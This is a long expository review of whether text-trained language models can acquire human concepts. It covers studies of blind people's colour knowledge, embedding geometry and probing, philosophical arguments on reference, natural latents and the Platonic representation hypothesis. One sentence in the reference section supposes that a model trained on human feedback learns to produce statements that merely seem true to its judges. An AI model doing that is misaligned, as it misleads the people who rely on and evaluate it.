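In a follow-up study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. They tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. As Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, participants first named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Nearly all the sighted participants said bananas are yellow, but only half the blind participants did.

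The researchers then asked how likely it was that two randomly chosen objects of the same kind would have the same colour. The groups gave much the same answers. Two strawberries probably match because they are natural objects of one kind, and two stop signs probably do because their colour serves a function, but two books may well differ.

Participants also imagined an island where an unknown people used unfamiliar things, such as green gems that supplied power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals. Blind and sighted participants again made similar predictions about which of these would vary in colour. This is the strongest result in the study, because nobody could have remembered the answer. Melanie Mitchell recommends this kind of test for machines, in which a learner has to apply a concept to a new situation.

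The groups also gave similar explanations. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility. Some blind participants gave a sensible reason for a wrong colour. For example, they said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat in the cold, according to a passage from the study that the cognitive scientist Sean Trott quotes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*.

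Locke was therefore wrong about understanding, though partly right about particular facts. Blind people may also make less use of the colour facts they do know. In earlier work that Kim and colleagues describe, blind and sighted people's similarity judgments of common objects correlated above 0.88, but blind people were less likely to take colour into account, even when they knew that bananas are yellow. Similarly, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people blind from early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, but less strongly.

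### Two codes for colour in the brain

Brain imaging suggests that sighted and blind people's similar answers about colour come from different brain processes. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared brain activity for colour knowledge in sighted people and people blind from birth or soon after. Some regions represented the colours of objects only in sighted people, while a region in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe (towards the front of the brain's side) did so in both groups. *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023) identifies the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, as the main region that needs visual experience to represent these colours.

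Yanchao Bi, who took part in both studies, calls this dual coding in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021). Sighted people have one code for the colour of a rose from the senses and another from language, while blind people have only the one from language. This supports Guy Dove's proposal that people keep a verbal store of knowledge as well as a perceptual one. It also counts against the constitution claim, at least for colour, because a blind person can reason about why stop signs are the same colour without ever having the experience that is supposed to make up the concept.

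Evidence from deaf people supports the idea that the second code depends on language. *Early language exposure affects neural mechanisms of semantic representations* (2023) compared deaf adults who had learned sign language from birth with deaf adults who had learned their first language late because their hearing parents had not signed to them. The dorsal anterior temporal lobe was less sensitive to the meanings of words in the late learners, although the two groups had similar sensory experience.

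The codes also seem to affect each other. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scanned 33 stroke patients who were judging whether fruit and vegetables shown in grey were normally red. The researchers then checked whether things of similar colour produced similar patterns of activity in the visual cortex. This relationship was weaker in patients with more damage to the fibres that connect this area to a language region. These patients also did worse on tests of colour knowledge, including one that used no words, though all of them could still match the word "red" to a red patch.

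So even a sighted person's visual knowledge of tomatoes may rely partly on language. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found that macaques represent the colours of objects without a developed language system. Human brains may come to depend on the connection to language because they grow up with it.

### Recognising actions without the limbs

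Researchers can run a similar test for movement with people born without arms. According to some theories, a viewer recognises an action by imitating it in the brain's motor system. If so, a person who has never had hands cannot imitate knitting or hammering in this way, and should find such actions harder to recognise.

In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments in which five people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as well as other people did. Another study undermined one of the main pieces of evidence for silent imitation. When people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, they are slower if the position would be awkward for their own hand, and many researchers concluded that people mentally move their own hand into that position. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in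 the hand laterality judgment task* (2012) reported the same slowing in a man who was born without arms and had never felt phantom ones.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza revised their conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). People born without arms still recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. But when the actor appeared only as a few moving points of light, they recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions. Having the limb seems to help when the action is hard to see. This can be taken as support for embodied theories, though with a much smaller role for the body than they first proposed.

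These results concern recognition, which is only part of a concept. A viewer may recognise sewing at once and still not know how hard to pull the thread. Cases like these can also mislead us about people without the impairment. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) found that some people with facial paralysis from birth recognised expressions efficiently, but warns that they may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. Other people might still rely on imitation.

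### From people to machines

Helen Keller comes closer than any of these people to the condition of a text-trained machine. Illness left her deaf and blind at nineteen months, and she had almost no language until Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand five years later. People who think language can carry concepts cite her books, which describe colours and landscapes. Others think words need grounding and cite the water pump, where she connected the letters spelled into one hand with the cold water running over the other, and her life fits both accounts. She still had touch, smell, taste, movement and hunger, and she had been able to see and hear for her first nineteen months.

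Every case in this literature involves someone who lacks one channel, such as a blind person or a person born without arms, but has all the others. These cases show that a learner can do without a particular channel, but they don't show that a learner can do without all of them. No human case could show that, because nobody has learned a language without any senses.

Colour is the best evidence for going further. It has no counterpart in touch or hearing, so blind people must have learned much of what they know about it through language. But they connect what they hear to a world they already know in other ways. Someone who explains that black fur would keep a polar bear warm has felt the sun, and someone who explains that a manufacturer chose red to attract attention has wanted attention and dealt with other people who wanted it. Blind people's brains also adapt. Markus Ostarek and Roberto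 Bottini note in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for understanding it.

For reasons like these, Emily Bender has objected to any analogy between language models and blind people. Trott agrees that the two are not comparable and uses the studies only to question whether human understanding requires direct visual experience. The studies cast doubt on that requirement and so remove one argument for a cap, but they don't show that a machine without a body will succeed.

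Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023 how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which is colourful to please children, and an instruction manual, which has no need for colour. All three gave more colours to the objects for which colour was useful, and the difference was similar for each.

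Their estimates for individual objects agreed less closely. An average blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, while GPT-4's correlated at about 0.5 with those of individuals in either group. For the difference within each pair, GPT-4's estimates correlated more strongly with blind people's (0.60) than with sighted people's (0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance). We would expect this if blind people and GPT-4 had both relied on language, but it doesn't show that they used it in the same way. Blind participants justified their answers by what the objects' makers wanted. GPT-4 sometimes did so too, but it also justified its estimate for the manual by citing manuals it had "seen", so its explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its answers.

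GPT-4 also did well on arbitrary colour facts, where blind people do badly. It gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. A person might never hear these facts, but a model trained on a vast amount of text can pick them up. Blind people's uncertainty about bananas is therefore a poor guide to what text-trained models will get wrong. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether such a model reasons from an understanding of why things have their colours or gets similar answers by drawing on a much larger memory.

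## How can text carry what bodies learned?

GPT-4 could identify aardvarks as brown because people who had seen aardvarks wrote about them. What people sense affects what they write, so patterns in word use partly mirror patterns in the world. A model trained on text receives only the words, but it predicts them better if it recovers some of those patterns.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning concepts from text to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. The measurements are useful because gravity produced the movement, and human concepts produced the text in much the same sense. On this view, text is a partial record of how people use concepts. Partial records can hold more than one would expect, since researchers have shown that tracking a single measurement of a moving system over time is sometimes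 enough to reconstruct its motion in several dimensions. Only experiments can show how much of a concept a learner can reconstruct from text.

### From word counts to distances

The table below gives invented counts of how often three colour words appear within a few words of "fire" and "sea".

| | Near "fire" | Near "sea" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Orange | 30 | 10 | 40 |
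| Blue | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Treating each row as a point on a plane gives misleading distances. Orange comes out 45 from blue and 133 from red, simply because writers use "red" so much more often than the other two. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]

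A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. For "orange" and "fire", P(*x*, *y*) is 30/300, or 0.1. "Orange" accounts for 40/300 of the counts and "fire" for 200/300, and multiplying these gives about 0.089. The ratio is 1.125, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is about 0.17.

| | PMI with "fire" | PMI with "sea" |
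|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| Orange | 0.17 | −0.42 |
| Blue | −2.00 | 1.32 |

By Pythagoras's theorem, orange is now 0.3 from red and 2.8 from blue, and red is 3.1 from blue. These counts put the words in the order of their colors in a rainbow, though the table contains no measurements of light.

A system that predicts words can learn similar distances between them without anyone calculating PMI. CBOW scores each candidate word by the dot product *w·c*, so words with nearby vectors get similar scores in every context. Suppose the training text includes "the coals glowed red" but never "the coals glowed orange". A system that has placed "red" and "orange" close together will still give "orange" a fair probability after "glowed", and will make a smaller error when the word appears there.

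Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the resulting arrangements can be so regular. Simple systems of this kind in effect learn a compressed version of the PMI table, which keeps the patterns that account for most of the variation. For months, the table has a special form. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so April is related to May as October is to November. Each row is therefore the row above it moved one place along. The main patterns in any such table are waves, and the wave that repeats once a year gives month number *m* the coordinates

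(cos 30*m*°, sin 30*m*°)

apart from a scaling factor. The twelve months therefore lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. Years in history do not come round again, so they lie along a curve with two ends. Places vary in two directions, and the same reasoning explains why latitude and longitude are recoverable from their vectors.

The researchers then removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle remained. Many other words vary with the season, and their links to each month are enough to put the months in order. Text can therefore convey a relation that no single sentence in it states.

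Transformers also use word order and longer contexts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that different models share an arrangement of concepts that co-occurrence counts alone do not explain.

### What models recover

Colour was one of the first subjects tested with real text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) drew on data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. The researchers used the names to give each common colour word an average position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances match the differences people see. They then compared the distances among 18 words in CIELAB with the distances among the same words inside three early transformers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of comparisons on which two rankings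 agree minus the share on which they disagree.

In ordinary sentences, the best layer of the model BERT scored 0.26, meaning the rankings agreed on about 63 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Vectors made from PMI alone scored at most 0.17. The agreement was modest but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "white elephant", tended to match less well.

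In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama 2 models represent where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and used a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in a model's internal state. They chose the weights using some of the places and tested them on the rest. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in position. Similar probes accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36 per cent of the variation in the position of places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

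A probe can produce a map that the model does not have. If the model stored only the country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training examples. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, while guessing would give 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. They consider this weak evidence that the model itself stores geography, and add that a map is not a causal model of how the world works. Learning such a map is also not very demanding, since Karkada and colleagues could read coordinates from simple word vectors too.

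More recent work finds that this kind of structure often appears in only some of a network's layers. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a recognisable colour wheel in the intermediate layers of several models, but it faded towards the output. The arrangement of emotions faded less. For tastes, the overall layout resembled the human one, but the distances between particular pairs matched less closely.

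The colour result needs some caution because the researchers gave the models hexadecimal codes such as #9B081A, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. Part of the wheel may therefore come from the numbers rather than from how people write about colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) also found that the match with CIELAB peaked in the intermediate layers, but the match was weak. The paper concludes that text-only models learn how languages organise colour, not how people perceive it.

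To judge whether an event could happen, a model needs some grasp of how the world works, which it has to learn from text that includes fairy tales and science fiction. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Brown University, tested this with sentences that differ in a few words. For example, a person might chill a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense).

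For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state at the end of one from its state at the end of the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction in the model's space, for example from impossible to improbable. To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's state with this direction and checked which was larger. They then tried the directions on other sets of sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), the method distinguished the categories at least as well as the probabilities the models gave to whole sentences, and sometimes much better. These are small models by current standards.

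A model can represent a distinction internally that its sentence probabilities do not reliably reflect. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance. For example, models gave a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer doing so, presumably because the words "brake" and "car" are related.

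Lepori and colleagues also compared the internal states with disagreement among people. They fitted a formula that predicts what share of people will call the event a sentence describes possible, based on the sentence's position along three such directions, and tested it on events left out of the fitting. The table gives results for one model, Gemma 2 9B, along with predictions from sentence probability alone.

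| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal states | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from internal states fall as the events become harder to believe, and are closest to an even split where people disagree. Sentence probability hardly distinguishes the events.

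Another of the directions, from impossible to inconceivable, tracked how easily people can imagine what a sentence describes. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely but can still tell them apart, so the distinction involves more than likelihood. A model trained on text had therefore picked up something connected with mental imagery, which it has no obvious way of experiencing. The correlation does not show that the model imagines anything, and the same caution applies to the colour wheel. But Lepori's team found preliminary evidence that shifting a model's state along these directions changes what it writes, which suggests that the model uses them.

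### Are these states about the world?

An internal state needs more than matching structure to be about something. Twelve points on a circle match the months, but they match the hours on a clock face equally well, so something else must make them stand for months. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept this point in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, though they think structure can help once other conditions are met.

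Piantadosi and Hill think critics of language models put too much weight on reference, the connection between a word and the things it picks out. People can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although none exists. They would also accept a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, so the stamps they have seen do not determine what counts as a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the concept depends mainly on its conceptual role, meaning its relations to other concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this account, a model that has learned such relations already has much of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one more part of a concept's role, important only for some concepts.

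Nearby vectors show only that a model treats words as similar. Conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. A colour wheel inside a model therefore supports the theory only weakly, and a model's success at drawing new conclusions would support it more strongly. Critics may not accept even that evidence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that even a model's "and" has meaning, although the word refers to nothing and suits the theory particularly well. Mollo and Millière disagree about such words, which they think may get all their meaning from their place in a structure.

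Conceptual role seems insufficient for words that do refer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets say the same things about "water" and draw the same conclusions, but each group's word refers to its own liquid.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word's reference comes from its history in a community of speakers. They imagine a logic student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence falsely saying that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about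 anyone. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, so he can refer to Peano without any experience of him or any true beliefs about what he did.

A model trained on the same sentence might also refer to Peano, but only if it counts as part of the community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Perhaps a speaker must intend to use a word as others do, at least in the simple way a young child does, and it's unclear whether a model can. Their argument still answers one common objection, because if Luke can refer to Peano without any contact with him, a model's lack of contact cannot be what prevents its words from referring.

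Mollo and Millière's proposal depends less on membership of a community. They hold that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it, so there must be a standard by which it can be wrong about the world. Pre-training sets a standard only for how well the model predicts text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also set a standard of truth, because people reward true answers and penalise false ones. A model trained this way acquires the function of producing statements that fit the facts, so a false statement fails by a standard outside language. The model is causally linked to the world through the people who wrote its training text, much as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people's reports.

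This argument depends on the quality of the feedback. Human judges reward what they believe, so a model might learn to produce statements that seem true to them even when they are false. Still, many of the judges' beliefs are connected to the facts, and some subjects, such as programming, allow a direct check, like running the program.

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé reject these arguments in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025). They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can draw on both texts and experience of the world, while a model works only with tokens, and a human reader interprets its output. They conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem by exploiting what humans have already grounded. They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles rest on perception, action and social practices,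 so a model that copies the roles copies only their form. They also reply to Mollo and Millière that anything in a model that tracks the world does so through human work.

Everyone in this dispute can agree that the model is connected to the world through people, but they disagree about whether this borrowed connection is enough for its words to refer. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that knowledge does not require direct contact, since people constantly use what they already know as evidence for something new. If borrowing ruled out reference, much of what people say about uranium and Peano might fail to refer too. Floridi and his co-authors can answer that people borrow only some of their concepts and have others of their own to build on, which was also Harnad's view. But that answer concerns how a whole mind first acquires concepts,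 and does not show that a borrowed word fails to refer.

Their definition of a sound answer also favours their conclusion. An answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

where *h* is a person's situation when asking, P_AI is the set of claims in the model's output, and P_human is the set of claims an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts. Anything outside that set is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. This is sensible for a customer service chatbot, but it would count a true discovery as an error if nobody could have drawn it from existing texts.

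### What depends on the answer

A model could have human-grade abstractions even if its words don't refer to anything, just as it could have them while failing Harnad's test for meaning. Reference doesn't affect which concepts lie close together inside the model, or whether it correctly classifies cleaning a cloud as impossible.

Reference affects whether a model shares people's concepts in Shea's sense. If a model says arthritis occurs in the muscles and its word "arthritis" refers to the disease, the model is mistaken about the disease, as a person would be. If the word refers to nothing, the model has made no mistake about arthritis, though it could still mislead readers.

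The question matters more for concepts that nobody had before. A model can inherit the reference of "Peano" from the people who used the name first, but a concept unique to machines has no earlier users. In mathematics, definitions and rules of inference might be enough to give it content. A new concept of a disease or a material would need some other connection to the world, perhaps through measurements or experiments. That connection would also let the system discover where human texts are wrong, which is difficult if it can compare them only with other texts.

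### What people leave out of writing

Text can carry a difference only if the difference affects what somebody writes. People seldom state the obvious, so film subtitles were a poor guide to the colours of animals. Lepori and colleagues note that text on the internet also overrepresents unlikely events. Indirect evidence can fill some of these gaps, as it did for the months. More text also helps, because some of it will explain obvious things to children.

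Skill is harder to recover from text. Floridi and his co-authors give the example of "grasp", which people understand partly by knowing how it feels to close their fingers and adjust their grip. Two people who pick up an egg with different pressure will probably both write that they picked up an egg. A model can't learn the pressure from such sentences, however many it reads. Engineers could measure it and publish the figures, but nobody measures most of what hands do.

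Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make over a lifetime. A model trained on millions of these recordings would have far more information about how the world responds to action than a language model has. They regard this as a difference of degree, since text contains some of the same information. They also argue that the recordings would not by themselves solve the problem of reference, because the model would still be predicting data produced by people's contact with the world rather than its own.

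Vocabulary also limits what text can carry, because people can perceive more differences than they have words for. In the data that Abdou and colleagues used, people gave the 330 colour samples 122 different names, but only 18 came up often. If writers use the same word for two shades, a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one they saw. Descriptions of taste can be vaguer still. A cook may be able to tell two stocks apart at the first sip but be unable to describe the difference more exactly than by writing that one is richer.

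## Would any capable learner arrive at the same abstractions?

The gaps in what people write matter less if the structure of the world leads learners to certain abstractions. A cook can tell that a pan is hot by touching it, watching water sizzle in it or reading a thermometer, and each leads to the same idea of heat. If many concepts are like this, learners with different bodies and different data should end up with roughly the same ones, and a text-trained model would just be learning them in an unusual way. Researchers have argued for this by proving when two minds must share a concept and by testing whether neural networks are growing more alike.

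### Natural latents

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that minds with many different designs converge on roughly the same ones.

A gas in a box is the standard example. As Wentworth (2025) explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how fast they are moving, so an observer's earlier knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. The only useful facts left are the total energy (or, equivalently, the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This limit comes from the gas, so it applies equally to a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

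Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a definition. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the molecules at opposite ends of the box. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that the parts are independent given the latent:

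P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that an observer could work out Λ from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of the box, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules at one end from those at the other.

A coin makes it possible to check the conditions with numbers. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it twice. The chance of two heads is

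½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

Independent flips of a fair coin would give 0.25. The chance is higher here because the first flip is a clue to the kind of coin, and so to the second flip. Once we know that the coin favours heads, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the first flip no longer helps predict the second. The kind of coin therefore satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because a guess based on one flip is wrong one time in ten. If each part is instead a batch of nine flips, the majority in either batch identifies the coin with an error rate below one in a thousand, and the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent. So whether a latent is natural depends on how the observer divides the world into parts.

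Suppose Alice describes the coin by its kind, while Bob describes it by its exact shape and weight. Both predict the flips equally well, and neither description leaves any correlation between the batches unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's description must then determine Alice's. Either batch alone reveals the kind of coin, so if Bob's description left the kind open, the batches would still be correlated given his description, contrary to our assumption.

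They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the first batch of flips itself as his latent, since the second batch tells him nothing more about the first once he knows all of it. Alice's concept is guaranteed to translate into Bob's terms only if the first batch alone determines it. Bob could also have chosen the second batch, so each batch alone must determine Alice's concept, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's, and they have the same concept under different names.

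The result tolerates some error. Suppose a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the majority side in one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, compared with one bit for a fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

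### What the theorem leaves to the body

The guarantee applies only to learners who already make the same predictions about the same parts of the world. A gardener and a text-trained model don't observe the same things, so the theorem cannot establish that they share the concept "flower". It could apply if they learned to predict the same observations, and much of the dispute is about whether a system without a body can do that.

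Redundancy suggests that a missing sense should matter most for information found in few places. When information is available in many places, a learner can miss most of them and still pick it up. For example, a hippo's species affects how it sounds, how it feels and what people say about it, and blind people can infer a good deal about its appearance from knowing what kind of animal it is. In contrast, the pressure of fingers on an egg leaves hardly any trace outside the hand. On this account, low embodiment should mostly affect concepts that depend on such local information, and should do little harm to those that summarise widely available information.

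It's uncertain how many human concepts are natural in this sense. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, as with the two single flips. According to Wentworth, the theory identifies which information a summary should contain, but gives much less guidance on how to represent it or on the laws that connect one summary with another. A commenter on the same post objected that "love" and "humour" may depend on how a particular mind is built. If so, they could be natural for people but not for machines. *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. The theorem could therefore be correct even if minds don't converge, and minds could converge for some other reason.

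### Do pictures and words lead to the same arrangement?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner would infer the same underlying reality from either.

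They prove this for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Two pictures then occur close together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the same. Some learners, when they have enough data, arrange their vectors so that the dot product of two vectors equals their PMI plus a constant:

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*

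Two such learners, one trained on the pictures and the other on the sentences, would therefore arrange the events in the same way, apart from the constant. The researchers also tested this with real data on colour. They counted which colours occur together in photographs and got roughly the same arrangement as language models had learned from text. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

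Outside the idealised world, pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that two representations can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. This resembles an embodiment cap, but it limits only agreement. A text-trained system might be unable to match a sighted system's representations exactly and still reason just as well about debts.

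To measure agreement, they give a set of photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each photograph-caption pair, they find the *k* nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear in both lists. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, from 0 to 1. In this invented example, *k* is 2, the vision model relies heavily on colour, and the language model separates flowers from food.

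| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rose | tulip, daffodil | tulip, daffodil | 2 of 2 |
| Red tulip | rose, pepper | rose, daffodil | 1 of 2 |
| Yellow daffodil | rose, banana | rose, tulip | 1 of 2 |
| Tomato | pepper, rose | pepper, banana | 1 of 2 |
| Red pepper | tomato, tulip | tomato, banana | 1 of 2 |
| Banana | daffodil, tulip | tomato, pepper | 0 of 2 |

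The models share 6 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.5. That is only 0.1 above chance, because each item has just five possible neighbours and lists picked at random would score *k*/(*n* − 1) = 2/5, or 0.4, on average.

Huh's team compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The score was the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. The team left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

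### Correcting for chance

Neighbour overlap is a local measure, because it considers only the closest items. Global measures compare the whole arrangement. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of items is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. Its scores also range from 0 to 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. When vectors have many dimensions and few items are compared, even unrelated random vectors get a substantial CKA score. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

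Their remedy was to shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeat the whole calculation many times. They then took the score *τ* that the shuffled data exceeded only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

Anything below *τ* counts as zero. With a raw score of 0.6 and a *τ* of 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is 0.2.

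Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration largely removed the global trend. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

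Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a global trend. The CKA score expected by chance is higher for some layers than for others. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance scores tend to determine *τ*, even if the real best match came from other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, calibration did not reverse the trend. They consider global convergence an open question and don't claim to have proved it.

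They also argue that the rival studies apply tests of different strictness. If one model places three items at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a rose, and another places them at 1, 4 and 9, the order of closeness is the same in both models but the distances differ. Shi's team proved that, in a simplified setting, two learners trained with different objectives can differ in this way even though both have learned the same relations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Agreement about which items are related remained after calibration, but it weakened as the researchers required the distances to match more closely.

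Learners can share abstractions without agreeing on exact distances, just as two people can draw the same conclusions about flowers while disagreeing about how much a rose resembles a tulip. The coarseness of the agreement is a more serious problem for the hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million images. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models of the same type stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other car near it, so both models choose that car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model can find a caption about the same make, so the two models make different but reasonable choices.

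Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest items out of millions are much closer together than the ten nearest out of a thousand. Koepke's own results fit this explanation, because the overlap stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. The two groups therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Pictures and text lead to similar broad categories, but there is little evidence so far that they lead to the same order within a category. More detailed captions helped, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

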